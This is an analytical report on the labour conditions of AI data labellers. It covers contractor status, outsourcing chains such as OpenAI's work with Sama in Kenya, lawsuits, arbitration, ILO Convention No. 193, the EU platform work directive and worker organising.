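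The platforms' main argument is that labellers have freedoms that employees lack. Labellers can turn down work, take a month off without asking and work for a competitor. An employee who did either of the first two would probably lose her job, and many employers forbid the third. Holecek, Kilberg and Kolesk (2026) argue in *How DOL Rule Would Preserve App Based Contractor Work* that workers' discretion and self-direction are signs of independent business in app-based work too. They wrote the article for Gibson Dunn, a law firm that has defended gig companies. Scale told Gazetteer SF that it offers flexible opportunities and that feedback from its labellers is "overwhelmingly positive".

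Many labellers do have this freedom, and it is the platforms' strongest evidence that labellers are not employees under the federal test, in which control is a core factor.

But the right to refuse work is different from running a business. A supply teacher can decline a day's work and teach at another school the next day, but she is usually an employee while she is in the classroom. Dana can likewise choose whether to start a task, but then has very little choice about how to do it or what it pays.

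Holecek and colleagues accept that the freedom to negotiate rates or work for competitors counts for less if something prevents workers from using it. On labelling platforms, the obstacles can be unpaid qualification tests for each new platform, ratings that workers can't take with them, or the risk of getting fewer tasks after refusing some. Whether these obstacles are serious enough is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between two labellers on the same platform, because someone who pays her rent from the work can't ignore her rating the way a hobbyist can.

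On 1 December 2020, in case 9 AZR 102/20, the German Federal Labour Court had to decide whether a crowdworker was an employee. The claimant accepted jobs through an app to check how shops and petrol stations displayed products. At each address, he took photographs and answered questions about the display. The work consisted of small, standardised tasks, though it was not data labelling. The app gave detailed instructions for each job, and he usually had two hours to finish. He had no duty to accept any job, and the company had no duty to offer him one.

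In his last 11 months the man completed 2,978 jobs, or about nine a day. In February 2018 the company told him it would offer him no more, and he sued to be recognised as an employee. Two lower courts ruled against him, but the Federal Labour Court found that he was an employee because of how the app steered his behaviour.

German law defines an employee as someone who works under another's instructions and in personal dependence on them. The court accepted that no clause obliged the man to take jobs, but it also considered the company's points system. Users who took many jobs collected points and rose to higher levels, and only at a higher level could they accept several jobs at once and combine them into a single route. This was how to earn a decent hourly wage, since driving to a shop for one small fee paid badly. The company thus got users to accept jobs continually without ordering them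 to. The court also gave weight to the fact that the jobs were simple, came with precise instructions and had to be done in person.

The man won employee status but gained less than he had hoped. The company had also given him notice of termination in June 2019 in case he proved to be an employee, and the court held that this notice was valid. It sent his claim for back pay to a lower court. He could not simply demand his old fees, because an employee is owed the usual wage for the work, which may be less than a freelancer charged.

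The reasoning could apply to a labelling platform that reserves its well-paid projects for people who have completed many tasks and keep their scores up. A labeller might have to accept dull, badly paid work to stay eligible, much as the man in Germany accepted single jobs to reach the higher levels. The argument would be much weaker for a platform that offers everyone the same tasks regardless of their record. The judges decided one case on its facts and did not declare all crowdworkers employees. Their reasoning has no legal force in American courts, although it fits the principle in both US tests that practice matters more than the wording of a contract. European Union law has since gone further by creating a presumption of employment for some platform workers.

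Platforms warn that labellers would lose their flexibility if they became employees. No law requires employees to have fixed shifts, but employment would give platforms a reason to restrict when people work. Suppose 1,000 labellers in California are logged in and there is work for only 600. If the law counted waiting as working time, paying the other 400 at $16.90 an hour would cost the platform $6,760 an hour. The platform would probably limit how many people could log in at once or ask them to book hours in advance, and those who can work only at unpredictable times might get less work. As contractors, the 400 can log in whenever they like, but they are not paid for waiting.

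## How do outsourcing, borders and arbitration weaken labour protection?

An employee has rights against her employer, but in labelling the employer is often a supplier whose work depends on one large client. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 staff in Nairobi after its contract with Meta ended. Sama had tried to persuade Meta to continue the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Kenyan law entitles redundant employees, but not independent contractors, to notice and severance pay of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year. But these duties fall on the employer, so a client that ends a contract owes the supplier's staff nothing unless a court treats it as their employer too.

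### Who decides what along the chain

A labelling job can pass through several companies before it reaches a labeller. GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs about 1,400 people to rate AI answers under a contract with Google, some of them through staffing agencies. The Nation (2025) reports that, after the agencies took their cut, agency workers made only about two thirds of what GlobalLogic's own staff earned.

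OpenAI outsourced its labelling work in Kenya to Sama, a San Francisco company with a Kenyan subsidiary, Samasource Kenya EPZ. In a chain like this, decisions and legal duties are typically divided as follows.

| | Price | Deadline | Quality rules | Liability to the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Agrees a rate with the main contractor | Sets the volume and end date | Defines the labels | Usually none |
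| Main contractor | Sets the local firm's budget | Turns the end date into weekly targets | Adds accuracy targets | Usually none, unless it is also the employer |
| Local firm | Sets wages and bonuses | Sets shifts and daily quotas | Supervises and checks | Wages, safety, dismissal |
| Labeller | Accepts the wage | Meets the quota | Follows the rules | |

The price a developer pays for labels limits what every company below it in the supply chain can pay. A supplier that has promised a fixed number of labels at a fixed price can protect its profit by paying labellers less or making them work faster, and labellers can complain only to the supplier.

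Some clients require suppliers to treat workers well. Facebook told TIME magazine that its outsourcing partners must provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support". But a labeller is not a party to the contract between the two companies, so she usually can't sue if the supplier breaks it.

### What OpenAI paid and what labellers took home

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers.

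OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior labellers who checked their work earned up to $2. Labellers therefore received 11 to 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. Junior labellers got a basic salary of $170 a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and a small commission for speed and accuracy. Sama gave a higher range, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the top rates.

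Sama said the $12.50 hourly rate covered all its costs, including premises and the salaries and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders. These costs explain some of the gap between the rate and labellers' pay. Suppose Sama billed OpenAI only for labellers' hours, and every ten labellers needed two analysts and a team leader. Sama would receive $125 for an hour of the team's work. If the labellers took home $1.44 each, the analysts $2 and the leader $3.74, their combined pay would be $22.14, or about 18 per cent of what Sama received. The other $103 would have to cover taxes, benefits, offices, computers, counselling, management and any hours Sama could not bill. Anything left would be profit, but nobody can tell how much that was without Sama's accounts.

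These labellers were employees, yet they earned close to the legal minimum for office work. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The comparison is rough because the labellers' pay figures are after tax.

The companies also divided responsibility for the conditions. Workers told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. At 250, a labeller would have just over two minutes for each passage, which could be more than 1,000 words. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. But OpenAI was involved in the labelling. When one worker could not decide whether a story counted as sexual violence, she asked OpenAI's researchers.

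A developer has ordinary business reasons for this arrangement. OpenAI needed a few dozen people for about a year, which would hardly justify opening an office in Nairobi. Sama already had premises and managers there, and it could move people to another client when the job ended. In February 2022, Sama cancelled the contracts eight months early and moved most of the team to other clients, while the others lost their jobs. Those who stayed lost the bonus for explicit material. If their basic salary did not change, a junior labeller's monthly pay fell from about $240 to $170, before any commission.

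### Short contracts and long days

In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026), three academics and five members of the African Content Moderators Union tried to find out how common such conditions are. They used company websites and workers' knowledge to identify 17 firms that sell moderation or labelling, mostly to North American and European clients. Ten had active operations in Africa, together covering 43 of its 55 countries. Some firms describe the work only as call-centre services, and workers who label data may have contracts as "customer service representatives".

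The map is useful for identifying companies but unreliable on their size. For example, it lists Africashore as having just over three million employees, which is implausible because that is more than Walmart has.

The researchers also surveyed 81 workers through the union's network. All but three were content moderators, though 18 of the moderators also labelled data. Sixty-seven were unemployed when they answered. Almost everyone who gave a location was in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named their employers had worked for Sama. The survey therefore mainly describes former moderators at one company.

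Of the 63 people who answered the question on contracts, 42 had contracts of a year or less and seven had none. Of the 15 people whose contracts lasted under three months, 14 had worked for Sama, as had 18 of the 20 whose employers had renewed their contracts at least three times. A firm that uses short fixed-term contracts can keep renewing them for years if the client stays. If the client leaves, the firm can let them expire, generally without having to go through a redundancy process.

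Many people also worked longer than their contracts required. Twenty-seven of 61 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours. Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 47 earned at most $500 a month. Fifty-two of 63 said they feared reprisals for speaking up, and that fear makes employment rights harder to use.

Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based research project that scores companies on working conditions, found problems similar to those the union found. It initially gave Sama no points, then five out of ten in 2023 after the company made 24 changes. A follow-up in December 2025 found that some conditions had improved further, but gaps remained in areas including living wages and job security.

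### Can the client be an employer too?

Under American labour law, a client that shares enough control over a supplier's staff counts as their joint employer. It must then bargain with the workers' union and can be liable for punishing people who organise. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, looks for substantial and direct control over matters such as pay, hours, hiring, dismissal and supervision. A detailed labelling guide is weak evidence of such control, because any buyer can specify what it wants to buy.

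GlobalLogic's dismissals in 2025 show how hard it can be to hold the client responsible. Ricardo Levario, who led a team that rated Google's AI, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on using its internal social channels and fired him in February for breaking that policy, according to Fortune (2025). Federal law prohibits retaliation against employees for organising. Google said that the raters were employed by Hitachi, which owns GlobalLogic, and not by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and that Hitachi was responsible as the employer.

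The complaint to the NLRB, filed that month, did not name Google. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025) listed the case as still open in December 2025. Naming Google would have meant proving that it controlled the staff, as well as that the dismissal was retaliation. The Nation reports that GlobalLogic also laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. Lay-offs on that scale are usually harder to challenge, because an American employer can cut jobs when there is less work, as long as it does not do so to punish organisers.

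Another group of Google's outsourced workers, employed by the supplier Accenture, has got further. Their jobs included improving answers from Google's search engine and chatbot. In 2023 they voted for a union, and an NLRB official certified the result. That July, more than 70 per cent of the 118 workers learned that they would lose their jobs, according to a union filing described by Fortune (2023). On 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that Google and Accenture must bargain with the union as joint employers, though most of the people who voted had probably been gone for years. Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026) explains that Google, which says it is not the workers' direct employer, can now contest the ruling in court.

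The joint employer test may also discourage clients from improving conditions. If a developer told its supplier to pay labellers at least $5 an hour, their wages might rise, but a union could use the instruction as evidence that the developer controls pay. The developer is legally safest if it sets quality standards and leaves wages to the supplier.

### Which country's courts?

When the client is abroad, workers have to show that a local court can hear the case and that the client is liable under the law the court applies. If they win, they still have to collect the money. Content moderators have brought several lawsuits in Kenya that test these points. Labellers who sued would make much the same claim, that a foreign client should be responsible for its supplier's staff.

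Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting, according to a summary by the New York University researcher Nothias. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that the moderators argued Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it.

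Meta replied that a Kenyan employment court had no power over a foreign company, and that the moderators were not its employees. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a judge rejected the first argument in April 2023 and kept in place an order suspending the dismissals. The court reasoned that Meta was having work done in Kenya through Sama, which was based there. Meta appealed and lost in September 2024.

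Winning on jurisdiction did not protect the moderators' wages while the case was pending. The court had ordered the companies to keep paying salaries until it decided the case, but a speaker in a Tech Policy Press discussion said that Sama and Meta had violated the orders. Settlement talks failed in 2023, according to *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

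In April 2026 the employment court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in a case against Meta and Sama. The summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026) does not mention compensation or whether the court considered Meta an employer. The wider dispute was still continuing in November. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and for investigations into the companies. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that thirty former moderators are also seeking 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and Sama.

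If a company refused to pay a Kenyan judgment and had too few assets in Kenya to cover it, the workers might have to ask an American court to enforce it. American courts often enforce foreign money judgments, but they can refuse if they think the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. The workers could therefore have to argue about jurisdiction a second time in the United States.

The Kenyan government also has reason not to antagonise foreign clients, because it wants outsourcing to create jobs for young people. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side in a separate case for this reason. This is an opinion piece, but the government's concern is understandable because clients can change suppliers or countries fairly quickly. Two of the union members who worked on the African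 mapping study say they lost their jobs when Meta's project moved from Sama to another firm, Majorel.

Labellers on platforms may find it even harder to sue in their own countries. The Kenyan court relied partly on Sama's presence in the country, but Pidoux and colleagues list companies, such as Toloka AI, that use African labellers without local offices. American wage law generally covers only work done in the United States, so it generally doesn't protect these labellers either.

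### Private arbitration

Many platforms require workers to take disputes to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling is normally final. The agreement often bars group claims too, so each worker has to bring a case alone. Such clauses can bind employees as well as contractors. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers may require their staff to arbitrate individually.

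The ban on group claims matters most when each person has lost a small amount. Suppose a platform has underpaid 30,000 labellers by $1,500 each. A class action would be worth $45 million, enough to pay for years of legal work, but a lawyer who takes a third of one labeller's claim would earn only $500. If one labeller in a hundred claimed alone and won, the platform would pay $450,000 and keep the other $44.55 million.

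The outcome of *White v. Mercor*, filed in a Texas federal court on 8 May 2026, could depend on an arbitration clause. The lawsuit accuses Mercor of misclassifying more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, an arbitrator would probably decide only White's claim, and the other workers would have to bring their own.

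An arbitration clause in a contract between two companies can also apply to a worker. Shawn Ford worked for the oil company ConocoPhillips through a consulting firm. His agreement with the firm incorporated the firm's own agreement with ConocoPhillips, which required arbitration. In September 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Texas overturned a lower court's refusal to send his case to arbitration, according to a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone (2025). A labeller hired through an agency could have a similar problem if her contract refers to a client agreement she has never read.

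Companies defend arbitration as faster, cheaper and more private than going to court. Privacy has some value in labelling, where clients often keep projects secret. Companies also argue that class actions pressure them to settle weak claims, because a single defeat could be ruinous. A platform like Mercor can also point out that one ruling might not suit all its workers, since a surgeon who negotiates her own rate may not have the same legal status as somebody who rates short videos for $16 an hour.

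These are reasonable arguments when a worker has a large claim. An arbitrator might decide the surgeon's claim for $20,000 sooner than a court would. The arguments are weaker for the person rating videos, who is unlikely to bring a claim for a few hundred dollars in court or in arbitration. The differences between workers don't justify a complete ban on group claims, since a judge can already refuse to let a class action go ahead if the members' cases are too different.

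Arbitration can also be too expensive for a worker to start. Uber's contract with drivers in Ontario required them to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about $14,500 in upfront fees. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Uber v. Heller* that the clause was too unfair to be valid. A court elsewhere might decide differently, and a labeller who reads such a clause may never learn that she could challenge it.

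Lawyers can partly get round the ban on group claims by filing thousands of individual claims together. ClaimsHero, a company that recruits claimants, is doing this for Mercor contractors affected by the 2026 data breach because their agreement requires arbitration. In American employment cases, the company facing the claim usually pays most of the arbitration fees. If Mercor paid $2,000 a case, 5,000 claims would cost it $10 million before any were decided, which gives it a reason to settle. But this works only if thousands of people sign up, whereas a class action for damages generally includes everyone affected unless they opt out.

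Workers' arbitration agreements do not bind government agencies, so the US Labor Department can still sue a platform for unpaid wages. But labellers cannot force it to sue, and in May 2025 it dropped its investigation of Scale AI.

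## What can new laws, worker organisations and pay standards change?

Until 2026 no international treaty dealt specifically with platform work, so labellers depended on national laws that differ widely. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted the first such treaty, Convention No. 193, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Each member country has four votes, two for its government and one each for its employers and its unions.

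Human Rights Watch, which pressed for strong protections during the drafting, lists data labelling among the online work that the treaty covers. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Bangladesh and the United Kingdom were among those that abstained. American opposition matters because American companies handle so much of the trade. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva identified 30 firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 20 of them headquartered in the United States.

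The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force 12 months after two countries have ratified it. No country appears to have done so by early December 2026. If none has, the Convention cannot take effect before December 2027. BWI's *Mauritius*, a bulletin from an international federation of building workers' unions, describes union leaders lobbying the labour minister of Mauritius for ratification in September.

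### What the Convention offers a labeller

Suppose Amina labels pictures at home in Nairobi for an American platform that treats her as an independent contractor. One morning she finds that the platform's software has closed her account, which still holds $60 of her earnings. Kenya has ratified the Convention, and it is in force.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers Amina whether or not she is an employee. Articles 1 and 2 apply to anyone who does paid work, online or in a particular place, through a platform that uses automated decision-making. A government can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if covering them would cause "special problems of a substantial nature", but it must give the ILO its reasons.

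Article 9 requires Kenya to ensure that platforms classify people correctly, based mainly on how those people actually work and are paid. The article doesn't define an employee, so a Kenyan court would still apply Kenya's own test to Amina.

Amina's pay depends on whether she is classed as an employee or a contractor. Article 10 of the Convention entitles employees to at least the national minimum wage, if there is one, but a government only has to consider extending it to contractors. All workers must receive the money they are due on time and in full, but what a contractor is due depends largely on the contract. If Amina is a contractor and her contract lets clients reject work without paying, she is owed nothing for rejected labels. The Convention has no article on working time, so each country decides whether an employee's waiting time counts towards the minimum wage.

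Article 15 helps Amina most. She can ask for a written explanation of why the software closed her account, and for a review of that decision and of any refusal to pay the $60. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in the process. These rights apply only to automated decisions. If a manager had closed the account, Amina would have to rely on Article 17, which prohibits closures on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

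Under Article 19, the law of the place where she does the work should "preferably" govern her terms of work, "taking into account the contractual arrangements", unless national law or another treaty provides otherwise. The platform's contract probably specifies American law, so a dispute over this article would be likely.

Article 24 covers agencies that stand between a platform and its workers. If Amina had signed up through one, Kenya would have to decide which duties belonged to the agency and which to the platform. The article does not cover the AI developer that buys her labels, because the treaty defines an intermediary as a company between the platform and the worker. A developer could have duties if it ran the platform itself. For instance, when people label on Microsoft's UHRS through Clickworker, Microsoft might count as the platform and Clickworker as the intermediary.

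### A strong treaty or a weak one?

Two detailed assessments of the treaty, both by people on the workers' side, reach different conclusions. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026) welcomes it mainly because it gives labour rights to self-employed people whom earlier ILO standards often left out. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, assisted the workers' delegates during the negotiations and had drafted a convention for the international trade union confederation. In Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, Sangam Tripathy, who advises a federation of Indian app-based drivers and couriers, counts Articles 9, 10, 15, 19 and 24 as losses.

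Much of the disagreement is over a few words in Article 9. An earlier draft would have had governments classify workers "primarily" by the facts. The final text has "mainly", followed by "among other elements". Tripathy fears that platforms could use those other elements to deny that anyone is an employee, for example by pointing out that drivers pay them a subscription. De Stefano thinks the same words allow a country to presume employment without proof of every detail. The text allows both readings, so governments can use it to protect labellers, but those that don't want to can probably leave their laws unchanged.

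Tripathy objects that negotiators replaced human review in Article 15 with the vaguer "human involvement". De Stefano replies that a review is real only if a person can examine the facts and reverse the decision, because software that repeats its own calculation will repeat its mistakes. This interpretation is sensible, but a platform could still comply on paper by having one employee approve hundreds of account closures a day.

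Tripathy and De Stefano also differ on whether a contract can override Article 19's preference for local law. Tripathy expects platforms to try to override it. De Stefano argues that courts should read the article together with Article 21, which requires easy access to fair ways of settling disputes. On that reading, a clause that sent Amina to a distant court over $60 would be invalid. Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion when Uber required Ontario drivers to arbitrate in the Netherlands.

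A government or court would have to adopt each of De Stefano's interpretations, and the negotiators ran out of time to write the Recommendation with detailed guidance. Tripathy expects the Recommendation to take another two or three years, and warns that without pressure from unions the treaty could become a "paper tiger". The treaty would do little for contractors' pay, but the rights to an explanation and a review would be a real gain for them in countries that have neither.

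### The European Union's directive

The EU has gone further with *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which creates a presumption of employment that a platform can rebut. The 27 member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A labeller in Milan would first point to facts, such as fixed prices, time limits and screenshots, which indicate under Italian law that the platform directs and controls the work. The law would then presume an employment relationship unless the platform proved that there wasn't one.

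This presumption is weaker than California's ABC test, under which the company has to prove its case from the start. It also doesn't apply to tax or social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, it covers only the period from that date, so workers can't use it to claim back pay for earlier years.

The rules on automated management protect contractors as well as employees. A platform may not process data on labellers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about them when they are neither working nor offering to work. Monitoring software like the program Katya had to install for Mercor would have to stop recording when the labeller finished for the day. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind automated decisions and their grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment. Only a human may decide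 to close an account. The platform must give the labeller written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and reply within two weeks if the labeller asks for a review.

Labellers can have their ratings and reviews transferred to another platform free of charge, which could make it easier to leave a platform that pays badly. But the other platform does not have to consider them.

The directive applies to any platform that organises work done in the EU, wherever the company is based. An American platform must therefore follow it for a labeller in Milan, but it does not cover Amina in Nairobi, even if she works through a French platform.

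| | Convention No. 193 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Platform workers in countries that ratify | Platform workers in the EU |
| Employment status | Governments must ensure correct classification | The platform must disprove employment once facts point to control |
| Minimum wage for contractors | Governments must consider it | No rule |
| Closing an account | Review on request, with "appropriate human involvement" | A person must decide and give written reasons |
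| Taking ratings elsewhere | No rule | Free transfer on request |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not in force | Four of 27 countries had met the deadline |

The four EU countries that met the directive's deadline were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Haász (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the beginning of December. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) cites unions' warnings that governments plan to use the opportunity to weaken their labour laws, although the directive forbids them to use it as a reason for doing so.

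A directive binds governments rather than companies, so a labeller in Berlin generally can't enforce it against a platform until Germany passes a law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive protecting whistle-blowers, but such cases take years and the money does not go to the workers.

### Rules made with drivers in mind

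Most of the cases that led to these rules concerned drivers and delivery workers. Simet and Bacciarelli's examples include Spanish couriers whom the Supreme Court declared employees, and an €825 million fine that Dutch regulators imposed on Uber in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The preamble to the European Union's directive does name tagging as an example of crowdwork, but labellers differ from couriers in ways that make some of the rules harder to apply.

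A courier's place of work is easy to establish, but according to the preamble, it is often unclear where online work takes place and who does it. Some labellers hide their location to get better-paid tasks, so a platform may believe that someone in Dhaka is in Milan. Both the directive and Article 19 of the Convention depend on knowing where the labeller works.

The chain of companies also differs between food delivery and labelling. In German food delivery, platforms use subcontractors to employ their couriers. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on this, so that platforms would have to employ couriers themselves. A similar ban in labelling could remove the staffing agencies between a platform and its labellers. It would not affect Google or OpenAI, which are the platform's clients and often decide how much work there is and when it ends. Under the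 directive, these clients are "recipients" of a service and have no duties to labellers unless they act as the platform themselves.

Proving control may also be harder. Someone who labels for three hours a week on each of four platforms has four separate relationships to prove, each worth very little. The directive makes this somewhat easier by letting unions and other organisations bring cases on workers' behalf.

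In other respects the directive suits labellers better than couriers. Platforms must now give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, which matters more to labellers because they may never learn who else is on their project, whereas couriers can meet outside a restaurant. Platforms must also tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them in each country, broken down by activity level and type of contract, and supply average hours and incomes on request. That could produce the first reliable figures on how many people in Europe label data for a living.

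### What labellers have achieved by organising

Turkopticon let Mechanical Turk workers rate clients without a new law or the platform's cooperation. The researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built it to collect workers' ratings of each client's communication, generosity, fairness and speed of payment, and a browser add-on displayed the ratings beside the client's tasks. There is strong evidence that workers used these ratings, because in an experiment by Benson and colleagues, clients with good reviews recruited workers twice as fast as clients with bad ones. The experiment did not test whether clients with bad reviews then raised their pay.

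Turkopticon's reviews of clients depended on workers being able to see who had posted a task and choose another client. Platforms with their own crowds usually hide the client and set the price themselves, so labellers there can review only the platform. Turkopticon's reviews of Mechanical Turk clients stopped being useful to workers when Mechanical Turk closed.

In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association is trying to build a more conventional workers' organisation. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes how the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job writing messages for AI sex chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. The association wants better pay and mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026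 it held a large event in a Nairobi park to recruit members and help them talk publicly about their work.

So far the association has made labellers more visible, but it does not appear to have won a pay rise or an agreement with any company. Its 800 members are a small part of Kenya's workforce, and many labellers there have no employer to bargain with. Contractors in some countries also risk breaking competition law if they agree on a minimum price. If Kenya ratifies the Convention, Article 3 could help, because it requires governments to promote collective bargaining throughout the platform economy.

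Workers at Covalen, Meta's supplier in Dublin, were employees and had a union, but Covalen would not recognise it. In November 2025 the company opened consultations on redundancies that reportedly threatened about 400 jobs. Many of the affected staff did annotation, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026).

Covalen offered only the legal minimum redundancy pay. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, this is two weeks' pay for each year of service plus one week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Someone who had worked there for three years would get at most €4,200. Staff went on strike several times in January 2026. The Communications Workers' Union announced full-day strikes on 15 and 16 January over recognition, working conditions and collective bargaining in *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union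 recognition* (2026). Covalen said it respected the right to strike and was already consulting its teams directly.

The January strikes don't seem to have won either recognition or better redundancy terms. In April Covalen announced that about 720 more of its roughly 2,000 workers could be made redundant, after Meta said it would rely less on outside suppliers for moderation. In May employees were striking over the same two issues, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*, and on 29 May they protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters. A strike pressures a supplier by interrupting its work, but that pressure is weak when the client already wants less of the work.

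### Scores and voluntary pay floors

Fairwork instead uses scores to embarrass companies. It studies documents and interviews workers and managers, then gives each company a score out of ten covering pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Silva found scores for four of the 30 suppliers to the big technology companies, and all four scores were below five. Two of these suppliers guaranteed the minimum wage, one protected workers' freedom to organise and none guaranteed a living wage.

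Sama, whose Fairwork score rose from zero to five in 2023, is the clearest case of a company changing after a bad score. Fairwork assessed the changes itself, which is better evidence than a company's promise. But Sama was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the score. The score also didn't protect the staff who lost their jobs when Meta's contract ended.

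Appen told Silva that it has since introduced rates that pay all its labellers at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said that it has safeguards to the same effect and that Fairwork's assessment was "overly subjective in key areas". Neither company's statement includes records of how long labellers worked for their pay.

A pay floor of this kind is worth much less if it covers only the time spent on tasks. Suppose a platform wants labellers to earn at least $9 for every hour they work, and they spend 20 minutes searching and waiting for each hour on tasks. It would have to pay

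9 × 80/60 = $12

for an hour of tasks. At a rate of $9, they would really earn $6.75. Prolific's minimum rate had the same weakness.

The best-documented pay rise came from organising. In 2023, after complaints and a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union, pay for Appen workers in the United States who rated Google's AI rose from $10 to $14.50 an hour, an extra $90 for a 20-hour week. About a year later, Google ended its contract with Appen.

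### Would higher standards drive the work away?

Clients can respond to higher prices by buying fewer labels or buying them elsewhere, and labellers who lose their jobs gain nothing from a better hourly rate. Appen seems to be an example. It cut at least 100 employees after losing its contract with Google, which had provided about 30 per cent of its revenue. The number of contractors who lost work is unknown.

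Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. It did not mention the pay rise, and its decision came a year later, so it could have had other causes. Pay for such work also doesn't seem to have fallen back to $10. In 2025, labellers surveyed by CWA and TechEquity, many of them at Google's other suppliers, earned a median of $15. The Appen workers may have lost their jobs while others did similar work for about the same wage.

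How much a pay rise reduces demand depends partly on labellers' share of the price. Of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, junior labellers took home at most $1.44. If Sama had doubled that and passed the whole increase on to OpenAI, the price would have risen by about 12 per cent, to $13.94, before any extra tax. These labellers would have earned less in total only if OpenAI had cut its order by more than half.

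On an open marketplace the effect is much larger, because most of the money goes to the labellers. In the earlier example of a news site with 100,000 comments, raising the pay from 5 to 10 cents would double the site's bill from $19,800 to $39,600. If the site had a fixed budget, it would buy half as many labels. The labellers would earn the same total for half the work, but some might have no work.

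A moderate minimum wage would not necessarily reduce the amount of work available if clients have monopsony power, meaning they can hold pay down without losing all their workers. It might even attract more people to the work. Dube and colleagues' findings suggest that many clients on Mechanical Turk had this power. A higher minimum is more likely to reduce the number of jobs if competition keeps labels cheap.

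Labelling is easier to move to another country than most work. A restaurant in Berlin needs couriers in Berlin, but a worker in Manila or Nairobi can outline the same pedestrian in an image. A platform that wants to avoid the EU directive could stop recruiting in Europe, though this would be harder if it needed German lawyers or native speakers of Danish. The Irish Times reports that the Covalen staff who were moved to other work instead of losing their jobs were mainly those with long service or European languages in demand.

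The Convention would still leave companies an incentive to move work to countries with lower wages, because it refers to each country's own minimum wage. A pay standard set by the client could do more. If Google required every supplier to pay at least a certain rate for all the time worked, no supplier could win the contract by paying less, wherever its labellers lived. American clients may avoid this for fear of being treated as joint employers. A law that let clients set minimum pay without that risk would remove that reason, but it would also take away one of the few arguments unions have for getting clients to bargain with them.

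## Are AI systems replacing data labellers?

AI systems can now do many simple labelling tasks for far less than people charge, and sometimes more accurately. Meanwhile, AI developers are paying large sums for work that requires professional experience. In 2026, Amazon closed the best-known marketplace for microtasks, and investors valued Mercor, the largest network of hired experts, at $20 billion.

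### The end of Mechanical Turk

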